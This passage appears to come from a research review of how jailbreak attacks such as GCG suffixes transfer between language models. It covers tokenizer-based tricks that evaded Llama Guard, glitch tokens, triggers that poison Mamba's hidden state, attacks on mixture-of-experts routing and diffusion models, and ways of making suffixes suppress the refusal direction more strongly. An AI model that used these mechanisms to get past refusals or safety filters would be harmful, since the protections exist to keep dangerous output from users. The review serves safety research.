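Token IDs used on one model can be reused on another with the same vocabulary. Geh and colleagues gave the segmentations they had found on Llama 3, unchanged, to Llama Guard, a safety filter with the same tokenizer. The share of harmful requests that the filter classified as safe rose from 3% to 16% on AdvBench, from 9% to 16% on Malicious and from 33% to 56% on Masterkey. This is transfer in a limited sense, but Meta built Llama Guard from a Llama model, so the two models share more than a tokenizer. Random segmentations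 might also have confused the filter.

### Text written to be split badly

An attacker who can only submit text can still choose words that the tokenizer will split in the wrong place. In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote questions containing such words, aimed at particular tokenizer vocabularies. In one example, "sixth island" without its space becomes six / this / land. Most of the questions were in Chinese, which has no spaces between words to guide the tokenizer.

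One study tested five open models on 44 Chinese questions, 11 written for each of four vocabularies. Each model got all 11 questions written for its own vocabulary wrong (55 of 55 answers). On questions written for other vocabularies, 141 of 165 answers (85%) were wrong. Text that one tokenizer splits badly therefore usually caused errors in models with other tokenizers too. The vocabularies share many common words, so they may have produced the same bad splits. The questions may also have been hard to read however they were split, and the published results don't include error rates for clearer versions.

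Error rates also depend a lot on parts of the model other than the tokenizer. On a larger set of 231 questions, generated from Qwen 7B's vocabulary, Qwen 7B got 80% wrong and Qwen1.5 72B got 40% wrong, although the two models have the same Chinese vocabulary. Wang and colleagues checked the questions that only the larger model had answered correctly and found that both models had received the same tokens. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because they had selected questions that misled the model used for filtering. GPT-4o, which has a different tokenizer, got 32% wrong.

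The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained to compare tokenizers allow a fairer test. On about 5,000 questions, many with everyday alterations to the text, two unusual tokenizers, one of which reads text byte by byte, made models substantially more robust than the standard kinds did. All 14 models had trouble with decorative Unicode characters and with technical notation such as LaTeX. Some altered texts therefore cause errors with any of these tokenizers, while the effect of others depends on which one is used. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that text classifiers' susceptibility to one manipulation varied with the type of tokenizer, and that Unigram models were unaffected.

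### Glitch tokens

A vocabulary can also contain glitch tokens, which the model never learned to use properly. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that made early GPT models behave erratically. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), tokens often become glitch tokens because they are rare in the training data. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly occurs in the second, training barely adjusts the token's embedding vector.

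Unlike the split peng / uin, a glitch token can be sent as ordinary text, because the tokenizer normally produces it from that string. Another tokenizer would probably split the same string into familiar pieces, so the weakness should not transfer to a model with a different vocabulary.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten recent models. Each model was asked to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and the token was classed as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens made up from 11.9% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 19.5% (Mistral 7B) of the vocabulary. The definition is broad, since the models failed only the counting task for between 15% and 29% of these tokens.

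Models with the same vocabulary can have different glitch tokens, because each model's training determines which of its tokens fail. Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70B version had 15,878, so at least 6,148 tokens that fail in the smaller model work normally in the larger one. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common between Llama 2 models, which it reports as a similarity of 34%.

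Tang and colleagues also showed that glitches usually come from the token rather than the string. For each glitch token, they looked for other tokens that spelled the same text and that the model handled well, then used those instead. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average without changing the text or the model. Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token works less well because other words may need that merge. In Qwen3.8 27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the merge, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails on it.

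The substitution also reduced unsafe replies. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them, compared with 6.1% after the substitution. They had chosen the substitutes for how well the models could repeat, spell and count them, not for their effect on refusals, which makes the drop more convincing. An unusual segmentation restored refusals here, although it weakened them in the experiments by Geh and colleagues. Whether the model has learned to handle the tokens seems to matter more than whether they are the usual ones.

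### Random re-segmentation as a defence

GCG finds a suffix by searching over exact token sequences, so a defender can try to disrupt the suffix by splitting tokens at random before the model reads the prompt. The model might receive "revolution" as re / v / ol / ution one time and whole the next. An attacker cannot fit a suffix to a segmentation they cannot predict, while ordinary prose mostly keeps its meaning when its tokens are split.

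The defence makes every prompt longer and lowers the model's accuracy on harmless ones. Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that segmenting the whole prompt at random would lower accuracy by about 7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 27% for OLMo 2 7B. Splitting fewer tokens reduces the loss, since accuracy generally fell as the token sequences got longer, but it also leaves more of the suffix intact. Both effects would probably be larger for users writing in languages other than English.

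Random segmentation may also make models less safe. In the first experiment by Geh and colleagues, it alone made models more likely to comply with a plain harmful request. They tested only one request that way, on three small models, but a defender would have to check that the method doesn't let through more plain harmful requests than the number of suffix attacks it stops.

Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by training the model on random segmentations instead. When Steger and colleagues did this with the Llama model that solved word puzzles, its accuracy under the most misleading segmentation they could find was 69.6%, compared with 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model did as well as before on normally segmented puzzles and needed no extra computation to answer. Ghosh and Jyothi found that similar training in English alone also made models more robust in other languages.

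Neither study tested refusals. Training of this kind might make it harder to get around a refusal by changing the segmentation, but it could also help adversarial suffixes transfer. If a model responds the same way to every segmentation of a text, its response to a suffix would not depend on whether its tokenizer splits the suffix the way the source model's does.

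## Comparisons between attention-based models and other architectures

The previous experiments changed the tokens but kept the same network. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would ideally take a transformer and a state-space model with the same tokenizer, training text and safety training, build adversarial suffixes on each, and test each model's suffixes on the other. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. The closest substitutes are older tests on image and text classifiers, and a 2026 comparison of Mamba with a transformer that did not involve jailbreaks.

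### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and applies attention to them, much as a language model does with tokens. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured how often attacks transfer between the two designs. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, altered them to fool the first model and counted how many also fooled the second. They tried three attack methods and kept the best result for each pair.

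Direct attacks worked on both convolutional networks and transformers, and the strongest reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. Transfer between the two designs was much less reliable. Depending on the dataset, images altered to fool BiT-M-R50, a convolutional network, fooled the transformer ViT-L-16 between 5.7% and 15.5% of the time. Images altered to fool ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-M-R50 between 34.3% and 47.6% of the time. Attacks usually transferred well between transformers, even though some tests paired transformers with different patch sizes.

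The two models are a fairly good match, because both learn from a very large image collection before fine-tuning. But attacks also transferred poorly between BiT networks and ordinary ResNets, which are both convolutional. One clear difference between them is large-scale pretraining, so training probably explains part of the gap that looks like an effect of architecture.

### Text classifiers that differ in one respect

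Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran the most systematic comparison on text in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained or fine-tuned 63 models to sort news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms until a model chose the wrong label. They compared models that differed in only one factor. As a baseline, they trained each target model twice from different random starts and measured how well attacks transferred between the two copies. The table shows how many percentage points transfer fell below that baseline.

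| What differed | News, greedy search | News, genetic search | Reviews, greedy search | Reviews, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenization mattered most and architecture second in all four columns. This is the best direct evidence that both can reduce transfer, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the attack. With the genetic search, changing the tokenization reduced transfer by at most 5 points.

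The result may not carry over to chat models. The models compared took words, characters or both as input, and these tokenization schemes differ much more than two BPE tokenizers do. The attack also swapped whole words, which may have favoured transfer between word-based models. The architectures were convolutional networks and two kinds of LSTM. LSTMs are an older design that, like Mamba, carries a state from word to word. Yuan and colleagues tested transformers too, but those also differed from the other models in pretraining and tokenization. Attacks built on LSTMs succeeded against the transformers 19.0% of the time, and attacks built on the transformers succeeded against LSTMs 35.7% of the time.

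### Mamba and Pythia

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compared Mamba 2.8B with Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size. Both models were trained on The Pile, a public text collection, and read up to 2,048 tokens at once. According to *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the Mamba architecture, both also use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and were trained on 300 billion tokens. However, Mamba is more capable, averaging 63.3% on that paper's standard tests compared with Pythia's 59.1%.

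The benchmark, RoBench-25, tests memory. Each prompt contains a research paper's abstract, then a short trigger, then up to six other abstracts, and finally a true-or-false question about the first abstract. The seven triggers are readable lines that anyone could write. Some tell the model to forget what it has read, and others imitate a finished answer or an error message. Le Mercier and colleagues report a skill score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The table shows results for prompts without an added warning or reminder, with the score converted back to accuracy.

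| Model | Design | No trigger | Average of seven triggers | Worst trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | State-space | 62.1% | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | 51.7% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Transformer | 100% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini | Hybrid, mostly Mamba layers | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Mamba lost about 8 points on average, or 62% of its skill score. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect. A fake message saying that the text had been deleted lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 points, but a matching message saying that the text had been kept still lowered it by 5.4, so the loss was not simply a response to an instruction to forget.

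Pythia's accuracy didn't fall with the trigger, but it answered only 51.7% of the questions correctly without one, which is about what guessing would give. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to address this objection, and its accuracy stayed almost perfect. But SmolLM3 is a newer model with chat training, and the task is so easy for it that a moderate loss of memory might not show. Jamba was just as stable, although seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. Its attention layers may have recovered the lost information, or a stronger model may cope better. The study's only well-matched comparison is therefore the one with Pythia, a transformer that couldn't do the task even without a trigger.

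### How new text can overwrite the old

The proposed mechanism follows from Mamba's rule for updating its state h:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the current token's vector, and A_t and B_t depend on that token. Suppose every token in the trigger shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size. After L tokens, at most ρ^L of it remains. The trigger dominates once that remainder is smaller than m, the most that one of its tokens can add. If ρ is 0.5 and the old state is 32 times as large as m, six tokens are enough, because 32 × 0.5^6 is 0.5. A transformer can still attend to the earlier tokens directly.

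Le Mercier and colleagues confirmed that short strings can overwrite the first layer's state. After one six-token string, that state was almost the same whether or not an abstract had come before it, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Yet most strings optimized for this effect did less damage than the readable triggers, so overwriting the first layer is evidently not enough. The damage was more closely related to the size of a middle layer's output, with a correlation of −0.97 across a handful of triggers.

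The effect also varies within the Mamba family. The same seven triggers sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the score of Mamba-2, a later version. However, a search aimed at Mamba-2 found other triggers that lowered its score to chance level.

A trigger string found by a search on Mamba reduced the accuracy of Mamba, Pythia and Jamba to chance, even though the three models have different architectures. The string contained the marker that separates documents in training text. Pythia was already close to chance, so Jamba's drop is more informative. SmolLM3 and two Llama chat models resisted the string. Le Mercier and colleagues don't count the result as evidence about Mamba's memory, because such markers can also disrupt attention.

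They also placed similar triggers in front of prompt injections. Combining triggers raised the injections' success score from 49.0% to 74.3% on Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. The paper presents this as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models. However, a fake finished answer alone raised the score by about the same proportion on Jamba (49.0% to 71.3%) and on Llama 3.3 70B (27.2% to 39.8%), a pure transformer.

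These results do not show whether jailbreaks transfer between the two designs. Neither Mamba 2.8B nor Pythia 2.8B had safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome, and the seven triggers were not built using either model. It is also unclear whether forgetting would help a jailbreak, since a trigger might erase either a safety instruction given at the start of a conversation or the harmful request itself.

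Giving an attention-based model and a state-space model the same safety training might not make them equally safe. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained several state-space image classifiers on attacked images as a defence. With one training method, a variant with added attention kept 37.5% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, and Mamba kept 29.9%. With another, Mamba kept 33.1% and the attention variant 25.8%. A fair transfer test would first have to measure how well each model resists direct attacks.

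### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how GCG suffixes work inside transformers. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The paper calls this share a suffix's universality, which measures transfer between requests on one model, not between models.

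The study concentrates on the last few tokens before the reply, which belong to the chat template. In each layer, attention adds a vector to the last of these tokens, and that vector is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. The dominance score of a suffix is

(suffix's contribution · total) / |total|².

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 4/16, or 0.25. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the total.

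Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether the jailbreak depends on this flow of information. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Almost all of the jailbreaks failed, but blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful prompts into failed ones, which made most of the failed prompts succeed.

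More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

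All the models in the study are transformers. The findings suggest that a suffix selected for its effect on a transformer's attention should transfer less well to Mamba than to another transformer, because Mamba has no attention and the suffix would not be especially likely to dominate its state. They don't predict that Mamba would resist suffixes in general, since a suffix could still dominate the state, helped by being the most recent text. Hybrids such as Jamba, which have some attention layers, might fall in between.

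### Moving the attack to the front

Dominance may also depend on where the attack sits in the prompt. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to build suffixes and prefixes, which come before the request, on five transformers with 7 billion parameters. They tested each attack on 100 requests, first in its original position and then in the other. Neither kind was better overall on the model it was built for. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen 2.5 (60% against 45%) and suffixes on Mistral (94% against 71%).

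Position mattered most when Vicuna was the target. In the last column of the table, a request counts as a success if the attack worked in either position.

| Source of attack on Vicuna | Prefix at the start | Suffix at the end | Suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 15% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 19% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 24% | 73% |

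Testing two positions gives every attack a second try, but that alone can't explain the increase. If each try had a 24% chance of success, at least one of two independent tries would succeed 42% of the time, but the suffixes from Llama 2 reached 73%. Testing only the original position would have missed most of this transfer.

The position of a suffix mattered much more than its source model. Llama 2 has the same tokenizer and basic architecture as Vicuna, yet its suffixes did no better in their original position than DeepSeek's. Perhaps any odd text in front of a request weakens Vicuna's refusals. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test random strings there, which would have shown whether this is true.

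Even when the tokens could go in either position, at most 1% of attacks from other models succeeded on Llama 2, and at most 5% on Qwen 2.5. The contrast between Llama 2 and Vicuna again points to safety training as an explanation. Suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna, while those from Vicuna never succeeded on Llama 2.

Eddoubi and colleagues found that when prefixes succeeded against Llama 2, the reply's tokens attended more to the request than to the prefix in most layers, and more to the prefix only in some early layers. They did not measure the dominance score, so their result is not directly comparable with the earlier findings about attention. Still, an attack can apparently succeed without attracting most of the attention in later layers.

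Whether an adversarial string comes before or after the request could matter more for a state-space model than for an attention-based one. A state-space model would have to retain the prefix in its fixed-size state while reading the whole request, so the prefix should become less effective as requests get longer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses attention, but in some of its other layers a router sends each token to only a few of many smaller networks, called experts. As *Misrouter* (2026) points out, the model's behaviour depends on the router's choices, which gives attackers another target. An attack that works by changing those choices would have no choices to change in an ordinary "dense" model, which has no router.

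*RouteHijack* (2026) tested whether suffixes designed to affect routing transfer between models, but only between closely related ones. A suffix built on one version of Qwen3 30B raised the attack success rate on the "thinking" version from 0.6% to 27.8%. One built on Mixtral raised it from 23.9% to 41.7% on a version with extra preference training. A third raised it from 18.5% to 83.3% on a specialized version of a Qwen1.5 model. The paper's explanation is that later training left the routing largely intact. But attacks also often transfer between closely related models that have no router, so the transfer may not depend on routing.

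The prompt-injection study by Hofer and colleagues is still the closest thing to a test of transfer between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Its results within the Qwen3 family show only that a router does not necessarily prevent transfer.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model uses attention, but it starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps rather than from left to right, using the text on both sides of each blank. The opening words need not be filled in first, so GCG, which focuses on those words, should work less well. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states that attacks like GCG do not carry over without new work, but its experiments cover only attacks designed for diffusion models.

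In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied attacks designed for ordinary language models to four diffusion models, using the requests and judge from the HarmBench test set. ReNeLLM, like AutoDAN and PAIR, produces readable prompts.

| Attack | LLaDA 8B | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream 7B | MMaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| GCG | 24.3% | 28.3% | 6.7% | 38.5% |
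| AutoDAN | 11.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 43.6% | 41.4% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2% | 38.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

GCG raised the attack success rate by only 7 to 12 points. PAIR raised it by about 25 points on the two LLaDA models and almost nothing on Dream, while AutoDAN lowered it on three of the four models. The results also vary between tests. ReNeLLM's success rate on Dream was 6.5% in this test but 74% in another that used requests from JailbreakBench and a different judge.

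Diffusion language models are not generally hard to attack. An attack designed for them succeeded on 47% to 61% of the same requests. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a 69.0% success rate for that attack on LLaDA 1.5, compared with 3.7% for a readable attack based on persuasion.

The figures in the table do not establish that jailbreaks fail to transfer between the two ways of generating text, because Gan and colleagues do not name a source model and did not try the same prompts on a matched left-to-right model. Safety training could explain much of the variation, since Dream also refused every request without an attack. According to *The Devil behind the mask* (2025), Dream's developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model, while LLaDA's trained theirs from scratch. If Dream had inherited that model's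 weaknesses along with its weights, it should have been the easier target for older attacks, but it was the hardest. A clean test would compare Dream with the model it came from, after giving both the same safety training.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models read text one byte at a time, without merging bytes into larger tokens as byte-level BPE does. Existing comparisons measure how well these models handle altered text. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model with 7 billion parameters solved fewer programming problems than a tokenizer-based one, 26.2% against 32.9%. On altered prompts, the byte-level model did better, 18.7% against 14.9%. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports that when prompts were put in capital letters, a tokenizer-based model lost three times as much accuracy as a model that builds words from bytes.

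Extra training does not always make a token-based model handle altered text as well as a byte-level one. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to process bytes, then trained both versions on altered text. On text with spaces between the letters, the byte-level version improved from 48.8% to 56.1%, while the original stayed at 46.6% after ten passes through the training data.

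None of these studies tested refusals or transferred attacks, but byte-level models could provide a useful control. Two byte-level models would always receive a suffix as the same bytes, so re-tokenization could not cause an attack to fail to transfer between them. If suffixes transferred no better between byte-level models than between similar models with different tokenizers, re-tokenization could hardly be the main obstacle to transfer.

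## Which internal changes go with successful transfer

Success rates measure whether a suffix works on a second model, but not what it does inside that model. Researchers with access to the model's activations can measure how far the suffix moves those activations from the pattern that leads to a refusal. If all suffixes that transfer produce the same internal change, a different tokenizer or architecture should block transfer only when it prevents that change.

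### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this pattern in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector called the refusal direction. They computed one for every layer and template token after the request, then kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing the model's other behaviour least.

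If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, an activation x has a component r·x along it. Arditi and colleagues erased this component everywhere in the network by replacing x with x − (r·x)r, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests, with Gemma 7B declining to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

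The direction therefore helps to cause refusals, but it is unclear what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and *HARC* (2026) separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. In the *HARC* experiments, PAIR's readable prompts lowered activation along the harmfulness direction but still activated the refusal direction. Some readable jailbreaks may therefore work without suppressing the refusal direction.

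Arditi and colleagues also studied one adversarial suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, much like the attention dominance that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured. Because this analysis covered only one suffix and one model, it cannot show which suffixes transfer.

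### Measuring what a suffix changes

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studies which internal changes go with successful transfer, using thousands of suffixes and three measurements. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the refusal direction pointed along the first. A harmful request alone produces the activation (6, 2), and the request plus a suffix produces (2, 5).

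Suppose a request's activation is (6, 2). The first number is its refusal connectivity, or component along the refusal direction, and the second is its component along an orthogonal direction. A suffix that moves the activation to (2, 5) lowers the first number by 4, which is the suffix push, and changes the second by 3, which is the orthogonal shift. A suffix that moved it to (5, 10) would change the activation more overall, but its push would be only 1 and its orthogonal shift 8. If refusal depends on the refusal direction, the first suffix should work better.

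Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the orthogonal shift combines movement in all the other directions into one length. Two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift could therefore have moved the activations in different directions.

Ball and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They ran GCG 100 times with different random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then paired each suffix with the 99 requests it was not built for, giving 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

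### What predicts transfer between requests

They then used logistic regression to estimate how each measurement affects the odds of success when the others stay the same. Because the 990,000 pairs reuse the same 100 requests, the regression also accounts for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger than others. The table shows the coefficients for a one-standard-deviation increase and the share of the variation in success that the measurements explain.

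| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Raising a measurement by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^c, where c is its coefficient. For suffix push on Llama 3.2, e^1.06 is about 2.9, so the odds nearly triple. But for a typical request and suffix with average measurements, the regression gives only a 0.14% chance of success, which the extra push raises to 0.41%. On Qwen, one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds by 21 and raises the chance from 2.9% to 39%.

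Push is the most consistent predictor, with a large positive coefficient on every model. Refusal connectivity has a negative coefficient, meaning requests that activate refusal strongly are harder to jailbreak, though the effect isn't significant on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift is associated with success on two models and failure on the other two. Its coefficient was positive on all four in an earlier version of the analysis that did not account for differences between individual requests and suffixes, so its role remains uncertain.

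The result for push is less surprising than it looks. Push is the activation along the refusal direction before the suffix minus the activation after it, so for requests that start at the same level, a larger push means a lower final level. The regression therefore mostly shows that models comply when refusal activation is low just before they reply, which is expected because the researchers chose the direction for its ability to control refusals. We learn what a suffix usually has to do to the target, but not why a suffix built on another model would do it.

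Similarity of meaning between requests matters much less. Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix built for one request works better on requests with a similar meaning, which they measured with a separate text-embedding model. Each standard deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of success by a factor that ranged from 1.04 on Vicuna to 1.25 on Qwen. Similarity explained less than 1% of the variation in success on every model, and at most 5% when they measured it with each chat model's own activations instead.

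### Llama's suffixes on Qwen, and Qwen's on Llama

These results all concern transfer between requests on one model. For transfer between models, the study covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 request-suffix pairs in each direction. There is some reason to expect the same mechanism in both models. In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) translated refusal directions between the two models in each of eight pairs, and the translated directions weakened refusals in the second model.

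Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, the regression results were much like those for Qwen alone. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, and the other two measurements also had significant effects. In the other direction, no measurement had a significant effect.

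Push may still matter in that weaker direction. So few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 that the regression had few successes to compare with failures. It estimated a typical pair's chance of success at less than one in ten billion, which probably reflects that shortage rather than a realistic probability.

Llama 3.2 might produce better suffixes, or Qwen might be easier to attack. Reversing the direction changes both the source and the target, so we cannot separate these explanations by comparing the two directions. Among the four models, Qwen was also the most vulnerable to its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 the least, which suggests the target's vulnerability explains at least part of the difference.

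Transfer can also depend on the source model. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had succeeded against more robust models worked better on nearly every target. But those attacks were readable, and the pattern might not hold for suffixes found by gradient search.

### What the asymmetry says about tokenizers

Transfer from Llama to Qwen involves the same two tokenizers as transfer from Qwen to Llama. If tokenizer mismatch alone decided the outcome, we might expect similar success rates in both directions. The large difference suggests that something else, such as safety training, matters more.

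Tokenizer mismatch can be asymmetric, however. According to *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025), Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 share 109,566 tokens. That is 85% of Llama's vocabulary but only 72% of Qwen's. Llama 3.2 uses the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, and Qwen 2.5 has only 19 more entries than Qwen2, based on figures in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026).

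If a search picked tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, a 20-token suffix from Llama would contain about three tokens that Qwen lacks, and one from Qwen would contain five or six that Llama lacks. Re-tokenization would then damage Qwen's suffixes more, which matches the direction of the asymmetry. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because many of Qwen's extra tokens are Chinese and GCG searches often exclude non-English characters. On a sample of 50 ordinary prompts, essentially all the tokens that Llama 3.1 used were also in Qwen2's vocabulary.

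Transfer can also be lopsided between models with the same tokenizer. Llama 2 and Vicuna share one, but Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 2 often worked on Vicuna, while suffixes from Vicuna never worked on Llama 2. The asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen therefore need not come from their different tokenizers.

Re-tokenization could still reduce transfer in both directions without changing the asymmetry between them. Suppose suffixes would succeed 8% of the time in one direction and 2% in the other if the tokenizers matched. If re-tokenization halved both rates, to 4% and 1%, the first direction would still be four times as successful.

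A more direct test would divide Llama's suffixes into those that Qwen's tokenizer splits the same way and those it splits differently, then compare how hard each group pushes on Qwen. A smaller push from the second group would suggest that re-tokenization weakens the attack before it reaches the refusal mechanism. Researchers would have to match the groups on length and word frequency, since suffixes that are split the same way may also be shorter or contain more common words.

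### Making suffixes push harder

To test whether a larger push causes success or only correlates with it, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward either a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. They built new suffixes on Llama 3.2 for 20 requests, using six weights for each reward, and tested every suffix on all 20 requests.

| Weight of the added reward | Rewarding push | Rewarding orthogonal shift |
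|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GCG) | 1.38% | 1.45% |
| 0.00001 | 1.77% | 2.65% |
| 0.0001 | 1.89% | 1.95% |
| 0.001 | 2.14% | 1.75% |
| 0.01 | 1.76% | 1.15% |
| 0.1 | 0.93% | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 1.01% | 0.10% |

The best weight for push raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. Choosing the best of six results exaggerates the benefit, but all four of the smaller weights beat ordinary GCG, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Success fell with the two largest weights, perhaps because the search put too little weight on its original objective.

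The result for the orthogonal shift is much weaker. The best weight raised the number of successes from 29 to 53, but each setting used only 100 suffixes. A single suffix that worked on all 20 requests could account for most of the increase.

Even the best suffixes in this experiment failed about 97% of the time, and Ball and colleagues tested them only on Llama 3.2, the model they were built on. The experiment is evidence that more push helps a suffix transfer between requests, but it didn't test whether suffixes with more push on the source model work better on other models.

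In another experiment, Vicuna wrote ten new versions of each request, and the researchers compared changes in refusal activation with changes in how often suffixes succeeded. Versions that activated refusal more were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which correspond to only about 1% and 3% of the variation. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to present a request as hypothetical, which can weaken refusals in other ways.

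*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) replaces GCG's usual objective with one based only on refusal activations. The best version succeeded on 91% of new requests, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG, according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases. But ordinary GCG scored zero on the study's two other measures of harmfulness, so many of its apparent successes were probably not useful answers.

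### Suffixes that lose their influence on the target

A suffix can suppress refusal on its source model but not on a target. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that the suffix distracts the source model from the harmful words in the request, but is too closely fitted to that model to distract others.

They measured this by adding "This intent is" to a prompt and looking at the model's prediction for the next word. They then removed parts of the prompt one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change meant that the removed part was more important to the model's interpretation of the request.

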